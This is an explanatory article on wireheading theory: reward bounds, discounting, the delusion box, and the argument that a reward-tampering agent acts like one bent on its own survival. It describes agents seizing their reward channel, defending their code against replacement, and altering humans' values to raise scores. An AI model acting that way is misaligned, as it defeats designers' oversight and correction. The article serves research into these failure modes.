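# Reward bounds, discounting and survival in reinforcement learning agents that can stimulate their own reward

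## Reward, return and what it means for an agent to wirehead or to survive

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a stream of rewards, which are numbers that score how well it is doing. Whatever the agent acts on is called its environment. Designers try to choose the rewards so that the agent gets the most reward by behaving as they want. An agent with enough control over its environment may instead take over the equipment that delivers the reward and set the number to its maximum, which researchers call wireheading. What such an agent would do next, including whether it would try to survive, depends heavily on modelling choices that most authors make for mathematical convenience.

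### Reward and return

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard introductory textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto divide time into steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state (or, in harder problems, an observation of only part of it) and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can, and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

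A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state if the agent follows that policy, and a value function gives the value of every state. Saying that such an agent "wants" or "cares about" something is shorthand for saying that the thing raises its expected return, so the agent would pursue it under its best policy.

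Plain addition works for a game that ends. It fails for a task that runs on without limit, because a reward of 1 in every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2, and the agent has no grounds for preferring the 2. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \gamma^3 R_4 + \cdots$$

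An exercise in Sutton and Barto uses γ = 0.5 and the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3, 2. The return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. Without discounting, it would be 12. The largest reward, 6, adds only 1.5 to the return because it is discounted over two steps.

If the reward is the same number R in every step, for ever, the sum has a simple closed form. After the first step the agent faces exactly the same stream again, one step delayed, so G = R + γG, and therefore

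$$G = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 this is 100R, so the agent values an endless stream of reward the same as 100 steps' worth of that reward received at once.

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also a rough measure of the agent's effective horizon, or how far ahead it looks. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total discount weight, and the first 459 carry 99%. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) formally defines the effective horizon as a span long enough to include all but a chosen small fraction ε of the discount weight, so ε = 0.01 gives 459 steps here. A step can be any length of time. For an agent that acts ten times a second, a horizon of 100 steps is ten seconds.

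### Wireheading

The word "wirehead" goes back to experiments on rats. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that James Olds noticed a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. He and Peter Milner then built an apparatus that let the animal trigger the current itself, and they published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the method. A rat with electrodes in its skull stood in a box with a pedal. Each press sent a current into its brain for at most half a second, and pressing brought no other reward. Rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour with the current off, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode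 in the best spot, they pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats would cross a floor that gave them painful shocks to reach the pedal, and they tolerated far more pain for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

Olds thought that the current excited cells which normally carry the rewarding effect of things like food and sex. That is what makes the case a good model for machines: the animal had got hold of the signal and no longer needed the things that the signal usually tracks. Rats will pursue the stimulation in preference to food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*. (The noun "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, where it means a person with an implant of this kind, and where such people usually die of neglecting themselves.)

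In a machine, the counterpart of the electrode is the reward channel, the route by which the reward reaches the agent, from the measuring device to the memory that the agent reads. Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward channel and setting the reward high, instead of doing the task the designers meant to reward. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward the less dirt it observes. If the robot can inspect and change its own memory, it can find the address that holds the reward and write the highest value there. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and that alters its sensors so that they always report a win. They distinguish the inner reward, which is based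 on the true result of the game, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The two are normally equal, but after wireheading the observed reward is 1 whatever the true result, and the agent's calculations use only the observed reward.

Textbook reinforcement learning rules this out by assumption. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible convention for writing down problems, but a real sensor or memory chip is a physical object that actions can affect.

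Wireheading is easily confused with a more familiar failure, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward without tampering with the reward channel. In a common example, which Majha and colleagues also cite, a program meant to race a boat in a video game learned to circle one spot, collecting points, and never finished the course. The game really did award those points, and the fault lay in the scoring. Majha and colleagues call this specification gaming and conjecture that it and wireheading are the only two ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designers'. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) instead treats wireheading as a special case of "reward hacking" in which the agent tampers with the measurement. Despite the different labels, both papers make much the same distinction. It matters in practice because designers can fix a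 bad scoring rule by writing a better one, but no scoring rule helps if the agent can overwrite the score. Some cases are borderline, such as a robot that loses reward for every piece of dirt it sees and can close its eyes, which is both an ordinary action and an interference with the measuring device.

Africa and Ting prove a short lemma about whether an agent that can wirehead would do so in the simplest case. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that honest work earns at most some amount r below 1 in each step, and that a manipulating action which yields exactly 1 is available in every state. Manipulating forever is then worth 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no policy can do better. Working honestly for one step and then manipulating forever is worth at most r + γ/(1−γ), which is less by 1 − r. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, manipulating throughout is worth 100, delaying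 it by one step is worth 99.8, and working honestly forever is worth 80. The gap of 1 − r does not depend on γ, so under these assumptions a short-sighted agent should wirehead just as readily as a patient one.

An important assumption here is that the manipulating action is available in every state, so nothing can go wrong for the agent after it has wireheaded, such as someone repairing the sensor or cutting the power. Without that guarantee, we have to ask whether the agent survives. We can provisionally say that an agent survives for as long as its stream of reward continues. By this definition, the can-collecting robot with the flat battery has not died, because its rescuers recharge it and the rewards resume, but it would die if someone scrapped it. The definition leaves open how to score the time after the stream ends (Sutton and Barto's convention is a reward of zero for ever) and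 which part of the agent has to last.

### AIXI, and why the models bound and discount reward

Much of the theory concerns AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program. At each step it considers every program that could be producing its inputs, drops those that conflict with what it has seen, and weights the rest by simplicity, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm, because a computer could only approximate the calculation. AIXI receives the reward as part of its input, next to the observation, but stands outside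 the environment. Anja Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) that AIXI's own algorithm is not computable and so cannot be one of the programs it considers. Taken literally, AIXI has no body that anything could damage, so theorists who want to study its survival have to add one.

AIXI and related agents are nearly always defined with a reward bound, which is a fixed lower and upper limit on the reward in one step (usually 0 and 1), and with some form of discounting or a fixed lifespan. The most basic reason is to keep the total reward finite. Combining a bound with discounting always achieves this. Without discounting, an endless stream of 1s has an infinite sum. Without a bound, even a discounted sum can be infinite. For example, if rewards grow by 20% a step and γ is 0.9, each term is 1.08 times the one before, so the total grows without limit. Jan Leike's thesis,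 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that unbounded rewards can make it unclear what an optimal action is.

Even if every policy has a finite value, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent that does not discount can claim a single prize at any step, and the prize is 1 − 1/n at step n. Waiting one more step always increases the prize, but waiting for ever yields nothing, so for every policy there is a better one. Theorists want to exclude problems like this invented one. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to claim the prize at the fourth step. More generally, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2014 that an optimal policy exists in every environment if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the agent has only finitely many possible actions and inputs. The thesis relies on this theorem.

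AIXI's rewards would be bounded even without an explicit assumption. As Heinisch points out, the reward is part of the input and the set of possible inputs is finite, so there is a largest possible reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter lists his assumptions and the purpose of each. The bound on reward helps to ensure that expected values exist, the finite set of actions ensures that one of them attains the maximum, and the finite lifespan avoids "various technical and philosophical problems". The particular limits of 0 and 1 are mostly a convenience. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that multiplying all rewards by a (presumably positive) constant and adding another constant does not change the optimal policies, provided that the probabilities of the possible next inputs always add up to exactly 1. This condition is important for an agent that might die.

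Hutter had doubts about discounting as early as *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. He granted that it handles the infinite sum but called it "no real solution" because it introduces an effective horizon that the problem does not require. The other entries on the list have received less scrutiny of this kind, and the reasons given for them do not cover what an agent would do once it controlled its own reward.

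In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an agent related to AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. They argued that the agent would use it to set its reward to 1, the maximum the model allows. When they also let the environment alter the agent's program, they concluded that under reasonable circumstances the agent would behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

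In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a cart has to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 for every step in which the pole stays up, and the attempt ends when the pole falls. The reward is at its maximum from the first step, so without discounting the return is the number of steps before the fall. An agent that has wireheaded is in the same position with respect to its own existence. Its reward is saturated, meaning that it is at the upper bound in every step, and no discovery or achievement can raise it. Only the length of the reward stream and its security against interruption can still vary. Whether either is worth much effort to the agent depends on numbers that its designers may have chosen for entirely different reasons.

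## How a wireheading agent comes to act like a survival agent

Ring and Orseau first consider an agent that can rewrite its own inputs and that nothing can harm. They then let the environment rewrite the agent as well. Survival only becomes an issue then, but how the agent responds depends on what it has already done to its reward.

### Choosing the delusion box

Their agent works much as AIXI does, with a reward between 0 and 1 in each step, though it need not give simpler programs more weight. In place of a discount factor it has a moving window of m steps. Rewards inside the window all count equally, and later ones count for nothing. With m = 1,000, a reward due in 1,000 steps is worth as much as one due in the next step, while a reward due in 1,001 steps is worth nothing until the window has moved on. (Ring and Orseau add that their discussion also holds for other computable ways of weighting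 the future.)

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. Every action has two parts: a program d for the box to run, and an action on the inner environment. The inner environment responds with an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the inner environment sends and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. The program passes everything through unchanged until the agent modifies it. To wirehead, the agent only needs a program that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation as it is.

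A learning agent does not know at the start that there is a box, or that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a box the high probability their argument requires. Their argument therefore covers what the agent does once it has good evidence of a box, but does not address how long finding that evidence would take. Ring and Orseau turned an existing worry into a calculation. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

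Their Statement 1 is that the reinforcement learning agent will use the box. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the reward per step it expects if the box exists but goes unused. The argument compares a pessimistic estimate of the reward per step from using the box with an optimistic estimate of the reward per step from not using it.

If the agent programs the box to output 1 and the box exists, it gets 1. If there is no box, the worst it can get is 0. Using the box is therefore worth at least P. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ in the worlds that have a box, and at the very best 1 in the worlds that don't. That is worth at most

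$$P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-\bar r).$$

The agent will certainly use the box once the first number exceeds the second:

$$P > 1 - P(1-\bar r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects r̄ = 0.5 from ordinary work will use the box once P exceeds 1/1.5, or two thirds. At P = 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.70 and leaving it alone at most 0.65. With r̄ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already earns high rewards needs stronger evidence because it has less to gain, and an agent that already gets 1 at every step has no reason to use the box.

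These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assumes the worst case for trying the box. In a world without a box, it assumes that an agent that tries one gets no reward, while an agent that doesn't try gets as much reward as any world could give. If the agent instead gets the same reward in that world whether it tries or not, that reward cancels from the comparison, and any P above zero is enough, provided r̄ is below 1.

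The upper bound of 1 appears in the calculation twice, as the reward that the box delivers and as the most that the agent could get in a world without one. If the box still delivers 1 but a world without a box can yield up to M per step, the same steps give a threshold of M/(M + 1 − r̄). With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds for M = 1, about 0.95 for M = 10, and 0.9995 for M = 1,000. If M has no limit, no probability below 1 is enough, because the agent could always be giving up a far larger reward.

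Letting the box output larger numbers too helps only if those numbers are bounded. If the box and the world share an upper bound M, the argument still holds, with a threshold of 1/(2 − r̄/M). Without a bound, the agent has no highest reward to program, because a bigger number would always be better. The argument needs an upper bound that the box can reach and the world can't exceed. It also needs the lower bound of 0, which limits what the agent can lose by trying a box that does not exist.

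Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and the reasoning behind them "arguments" because they do not claim the rigour of theorems and proofs. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also describes the arguments as formally written but incomplete. This matters little for Statement 1 because its algebra is sound. Whether the result applies to a given agent depends on whether its assumptions fit that agent.

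### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agent has nothing to lose by using the box. In the second stage, Ring and Orseau move the agent's code into the inner environment, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. The action gains a third part, in which the agent proposes the code that should run next. The environment then returns the code that actually will run, which may be different. In this model the agent dies if its environment replaces its code with something that no longer pursues its goal. (A companion paper gave the environment read-only access to the code, and is the source of a thought experiment that LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes, in which the agent can collect a very high reward by making itself unable to choose any further actions.)

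The survival agent, defined for comparison, has a utility of 1 in every step in which its code is identical to the code it started with, and 0 in every other step. It uses the same moving window as the reinforcement learning agent, so its only aim is to keep its original code running for as many of the next m steps as it can.

Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. To get an exact result, Ring and Orseau allow only two programs to be in control, the original agent and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action on the inner environment, sets the box to output 0, and proposes itself as the next program. They also assume that the information part of the observation can hold everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so the agent can overwrite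 its reward and still see what is going on around it. "Optimal" here means that the agent already knows exactly how its environment works.

The argument then runs in both directions. If the original code was in control in the previous step, the reward is 1, because the agent will have programmed the box to output 1. (A lower reward would mean that it was not acting optimally.) If the original code was not in control, the simpleton was, and the reward is 0. In symbols, with $c_0$ for the original code,

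$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0.$$

So the reward in each step records whether the agent's code survived. The expected total reward is the expected number of steps in the window for which the original code stays in control, which is what the survival agent maximises. (The paper defines the survival agent using the code in the current step, while the argument uses the code one step earlier, but this affects only the far edge of the window.) The two agents deal with everything except the box in the same way. They differ over the box because the survival agent gains nothing by setting its reward to 1.

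As an invented example of this equivalence, suppose the window is 100 steps long and in each step there is a 2% chance that the environment permanently installs the simpleton. An agent that does nothing to prevent this lasts about 42.5 steps on average. If it instead spends the first 50 steps building a defence that removes the danger for good, it has only a 36% chance of surviving to finish, but its expected survival rises to 49.4 steps. The survival agent therefore builds the defence. The wireheading agent does too, because the box runs its program alongside the agent's actions in the world and gives it a reward of 1 in every step while it builds.

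Suppose instead that the agent can't stimulate itself while it builds. Building then earns no reward for 50 steps, and its expected total reward falls to 18.2, while staying put and stimulating itself still yields 42.5. The survival agent still builds, but the wireheading agent stays put and accepts the risk. Statement 6 therefore holds only if stimulation doesn't keep the agent from doing other things.

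Rats with electrodes were in the second situation. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the original rat experiments for reinforcement learning agents. The analogy is good for the choice to wirehead but poor for survival, because the rat had to keep pressing the pedal, and every press took time it could have spent eating. Ring and Orseau compare the box to human drug use and point out a similar difference, which is that their agent can still reason and receive information about the world.

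The result also depends on the agent still receiving the rest of its observation after it programs the box. If programming the box blanked that out, the agent could not see a threat coming and would have to give up some reward to look around. What replaces the agent matters too. If the new program kept the box at 1, the reward would continue without the original code, so a reward-maximising agent would have no reason to prevent the change, but the survival agent would still resist it. The choice of 0 as the simpleton's reward also matters. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved that shifting the reward scale can turn an agent like AIXI from self-preserving to suicidal.

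In Ring and Orseau's special case, there is also nothing that can jam the box or disconnect it from the agent, so the agent only has to guard the code. A physical system with a reward channel would have to guard the channel as well.

A learning agent will not necessarily reach the optimal policy, although Ring and Orseau say it is reasonable to assume that it would behave much like the optimal agent and match it in the limit. Their Statement 5 describes an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and restores it in the next. Once the agent thinks this sufficiently likely, it never tries the action again, so if the real environment later stops punishing the action, the agent will never find out. An agent that stops exploring in this way could miss information that would have helped it survive.

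Under all these conditions, Statement 6 is close to true by definition, because the reward has become a survival indicator and an agent that maximises a survival indicator is a survival agent. Whether the result applies to real agents depends on how closely they meet these conditions. Later writers have often stated the conclusion without the conditions. For instance, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering with its reward in the future would give an AI agent a strong goal of self-preservation.

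### Agents that seek goals, predictions or knowledge

Ring and Orseau put three other kinds of agent through the same two stages. The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves that value. It judges success only by its observations, so it can program the box to show it a false success. If three fake observations would be enough and reaching the goal in the world would take ten steps, the agent prefers the box as soon as its probability of having one exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. This is far below the reinforcement learning agent's thresholds, because the fake saves seven steps and each doubles the value of success.

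The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros, so its predictions are always correct.

A reinforcement learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave its observations intact, because the reward is a separate number. A goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, which leaves it blind. This doesn't matter while the agent is invulnerable, but once the environment can rewrite its code, the agent has to know what is happening in order to protect itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Alternatively, it might pursue its goal honestly. They describe a "cruel dilemma" for the prediction-seeking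 agent, which has to watch the world to protect itself, but every look at a complicated world risks a wrong prediction. An optimal prediction-seeker, which already knows how its environment works, behaves similarly to the survival agent, though one that is still learning may find the box too attractive to leave.

The knowledge-seeking agent differs because it gains little from the box. It seeks the history of observations that it had considered least probable, since improbable observations rule out many of the programs that could have been its environment. A box the agent has programmed can only return what the agent put in. Using it constantly would not rule out any environment that contains a box, while observing the inner environment could rule out more. Ring and Orseau therefore argue in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. The agent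 must still avoid being replaced, because it needs its intelligence to find surprising things, but survival has no value to it unless it also learns. Ring and Orseau conclude that it can't be reduced to a survival agent, and that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI.

That recommendation is vulnerable to noise. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the argument works if programs in the delusion box can't produce random observations. A box that could generate random numbers would give the agent an endless supply of improbable inputs. Noise can also be a problem without a box. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that agents which seek entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their inputs are, perform poorly in environments with random elements, because the noise distracts them from identifying their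 environment.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, shows this in a small grid world where one tile next to the agent's starting position produces random observations. Two versions of the entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. A third agent, whose utility depended only on how much an observation changed its beliefs about the environment, ignored the tile and explored normally. Its design comes from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which showed that such an agent does not treat noise as information. The problem with noise therefore seems fixable, but this fix doesn't help designers who want an agent to do something other than learn.

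### Hibbard's reply

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted a way to avoid the box that would work for agents with ordinary tasks. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he traces the problem to agents whose utility depends only on their observations. Hibbard notes that people, by contrast, care about things they can't currently see. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs themselves. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

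In his proposal, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the model, including things it can't observe directly. The model also includes the effects of the agent's own actions, so the agent can work out that certain actions would corrupt its observations.

Hibbard illustrates this with a toy environment of three on/off variables that normally follow a fixed cycle. At each step, there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value and disrupts the cycle. The agent sees two of the variables and guesses the third, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It can also overwrite its observations with any values, which amounts to having a delusion box, but Hibbard shows that it won't. Its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right, and fake observations don't increase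 that probability. If it blinds itself, the random errors gradually make its estimate of the third variable worse, so it has a reason to keep looking.

In his second example, the agent tries to predict an observable variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. An agent that watches is certain of three predictions in every four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that permanently overwrites its observations can only guess, so it averages 0.5. A reinforcement learning agent in the same world would choose the box, because the reward of 1 that it could write for itself is higher than 0.875.

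Everitt and Hutter later gave a short formal version of the reply. They split the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, meaning whatever the agent's sensors do to the reward. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the delusion drops out of the expected utility, and the agent gains nothing by changing it. The condition is necessary. Everitt and Hutter construct an agent whose utility is a function of the whole state of the world but happens to read off the reward after the sensors have altered it. That agent likes delusion as much as any reinforcement learner does. Computing utility from a model of the world only helps if the utility function refers to the right part of the model. (Hibbard told them privately that his own utility functions are different in spirit from theirs, although they think that a similar argument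 covers both.)

Their theorem is also weaker than Hibbard's examples in one respect. It shows that an agent that acts once has no incentive to delude itself, but the agent could still do so by accident. Hibbard's agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it will need them for its next guess. He admits that this reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model can stop watching and lose nothing.

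Hibbard presents two examples but no general theorem about avoiding the box. He acknowledges that the designer must write a utility function that refers to things before the agent has learned the model in which they will appear. He imagines a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must then find matches for "John Smith" and his health in its learned model, and the search could fail or pick out the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter regard this as the main drawback, especially if the agent's internal representation is as opaque as a neural network's. Reinforcement learning became popular partly because it spares designers this work by letting them simply reward what they like.

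*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) bases utility on the values that humans would assign to the agent's history. This brings back a version of the original problem, because the agent could raise its score by changing the humans so that they are easier to please. Hibbard's remedy is to give a value of 0 to past actions that raised the score by changing people's values. Whether the agent would then avoid such actions in future depends on how well its model generalises, and Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would.

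The reply also addresses only the first of Ring and Orseau's two stages. Hibbard proves that an agent won't choose to rewrite its own utility function if it makes only changes that strictly improve its expected utility. But he assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and Ring and Orseau allow it to do both when they introduce death. Hibbard's 2015 paper repeats Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems will protect themselves because they cannot achieve their goals if they are damaged, and it does not suggest that a better utility function would make agents indifferent to survival. An agent that looked after John Smith would also have that reason to stay in existence, as long as it expected him to be less healthy without it.

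## What the upper limit on reward does

Ring and Orseau's threshold for using the delusion box depended on the reward having an upper bound. The bound matters again once the agent is using the box, because it fixes the most that any one step can be worth. If an agent with saturated reward receives R per step for T steps and nothing afterwards, its return is

$$G_T = R + \gamma R + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}R = R\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

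The designers fixed γ, and R is already at its maximum, so the agent can raise its return only by increasing T. At γ = 0.99, the return is 63.4R over 100 steps, 86.6R over 200 steps and 100R over infinitely many steps.

### One dose, then death

Suppose someone offers this agent a single large reward B in the next step, after which it dies and every later step counts as 0. If it refuses, it goes on receiving R per step for ever. It does better to accept only if

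$$B > \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 the dose has to exceed 100R. The agent would turn down 99R and die for 101R.

A cap of R per step rules out such a dose. The dose can give at most R, which the agent will get in the next step anyway. Refusing is better even if the stimulation would last only two steps, since R + γR is more than R. A saturated agent will therefore never give up even one further step of stimulation for a dose.

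The cap gives less protection to an agent that still relies on ordinary rewards. If its task yields a reward of r per step and the cap is M, a single self-administered reward of M followed by death is worth more than working forever when r is less than (1−γ)M. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is 1% of the cap. For example, an agent that receives 0.005 per step under a cap of 1 has a discounted future return of 0.5, so it would accept death in exchange for a single reward of 1 unless it could find a better option.

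Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of an agent that can risk its life for a higher reward. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends permanently before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, the second's 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the risky action gave a reward of x instead, always choosing it would be worth x/3, so the agent should take the risk if x is above 3. A reward bound of 3 or less is therefore enough to make the agent choose the safe action, without changing how it discounts future rewards.

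### Rewards without a cap

Without a cap, the agent's choice depends on which rewards it can get. If it can get only R per step by its own efforts and someone else offers it a fatal dose worth 1,000R, it takes the dose. If it can write any number into its reward channel, no policy is best, because it could always have written a larger number.

This resembles the prize that grows with every step of waiting, which Wyeth and Hutter also use as a warning. They trace the problem to a lack of continuity. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if the effect that future events can have on the total shrinks toward zero the further off they are. The prize breaks this condition because, however late the decision comes, claiming the prize rather than never claiming it changes the total by almost 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which a cap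 and a discount together ensure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, everything that happens after step 1,000 can change the return by at most about 0.004. Without a cap, there is no such limit, because a single reward at step 1,001 could outweigh all the earlier ones.

In a real machine, the number format caps reward even if nobody meant to set a limit. An unsigned 32-bit integer can't go above 4,294,967,295. The usual floating-point format also has a code for infinity. Infinity plus infinity is still infinity in this arithmetic, so an agent that writes infinity into its reward once has an infinite return whatever happens next. Further infinite rewards wouldn't increase that return, and the agent could die immediately without reducing it.

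An agent might instead be able to raise its reward only gradually, for example by building more memory to hold a longer number. If the reward it can reach starts at R and grows by a factor g per step, the return is

$$G = R + g\gamma R + (g\gamma)^2R + \cdots = \frac{R}{1-g\gamma},$$

as long as gγ is below 1. Growth therefore has the same effect as weaker discounting, with gγ in place of γ. With g = 1.005 and γ = 0.99, the stream is worth about 198 times its first reward, compared with 100 times if the reward stays level. The dose has to be nearly twice as large to tempt the agent. At 1% growth per step, the stream is worth 10,000 times its first reward. At 1.1%, gγ is above 1, the sum diverges, and no finite dose is large enough.

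An agent can easily reach this kind of growth, since each extra binary digit of memory doubles the largest number it can store. If it adds one digit every 100 steps and always writes the largest number that fits, the discounted sum of its rewards at γ = 0.99 is about 237 times the first reward. If it adds one every 68 steps or faster, the sum diverges.

A divergent sum doesn't make the agent more careful, though. Suppose one plan gives it a 50% chance of surviving forever and another gives it 99%. If surviving forever brings an infinite return, both plans have an infinite expected return. The agent would refuse every finite dose but have no reason to prefer the safer plan.

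In practice the agent would presumably run out of material for memory eventually, which would cap its reward even if the designers had not, and the discounted sum would be finite again. But until then the agent may care a great deal about its survival. If its reward doubles in each of the next 20 steps and then stays level, the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is about 87 million times the first reward. Nearly all of that comes after the growth has ended, so an agent that dies in the first few steps loses almost all of it.

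Growth in the dose can also keep an agent alive, but for a different reason. Suppose the dose grows by 2% for every step that the agent waits. After discounting, each step of waiting multiplies the dose's value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01. Taking the dose one step later is always better than taking it now, so an agent that reconsiders at every step will keep putting it off. It will live forever on its ordinary R per step, without aiming to survive.

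### When expected utility is undefined

In these examples the agent knows what each option will bring. AIXI and similar agents don't, so they have to average utility over every environment that could be producing their inputs. If utility is unbounded, that average may not exist.

For example, suppose an agent gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to an endless list of environments, which yield utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each environment adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. If an agent considers every computable environment, its designers can't avoid this problem just by choosing a utility function that grows more slowly. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that a computable utility function gives such agents convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

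That proof concerns an agent that gives its environment a single input. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to an agent that goes on interacting with its environment. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment some positive probability, and a computer can calculate a lower limit for that probability from the environment's program.
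- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- For any number, however large, a computer can find a finite string of perceptions which guarantees a utility above it.

The proof works because short programs can output enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. No computer program can calculate B(n) for every n, and de Blanc shows that for any function f that a computer can calculate, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many values of n.

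He then builds an environment around each of these record-setting programs. The environment agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, then runs the program, gets a huge number, and searches for a string of perceptions whose utility is at least that high. A slowly growing utility function doesn't help, because the environment can just search for longer. The agent may consider each of these environments very improbable, but the lower limits on their probabilities are computable, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset B every time. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

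If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't fix this, because some environments with extreme utilities will always fit the evidence so far.

An agent of this kind can't decide whether to accept a dose followed by death. Some of the environments it considers possible give vast rewards if it accepts, others do so if it refuses, and neither option has an expected utility that it could compare with the other. Discounting alone doesn't solve this, because a reward in the next step can already be as large as the proof requires. A per-step cap alone doesn't solve it either, because one of the computable environments gives a reward of 1 in every step forever, whatever the agent does. A cap and a discount together limit the return, so both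 options have expected utilities that the agent can compare.

de Blanc considers several ways out and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. An agent could also consider fewer environments, as any practical system has to. A utility function that no computer can calculate might escape the theorem too. His remaining suggestion is to let utility depend on more than perceptions. He calls the assumption that it doesn't perhaps the most questionable one in the paper, and compares it to supposing that people care only about their perception of their family and friends. For an agent that can wirehead, however, it is just the right assumption, because such an agent's return depends only on the rewards it perceives.

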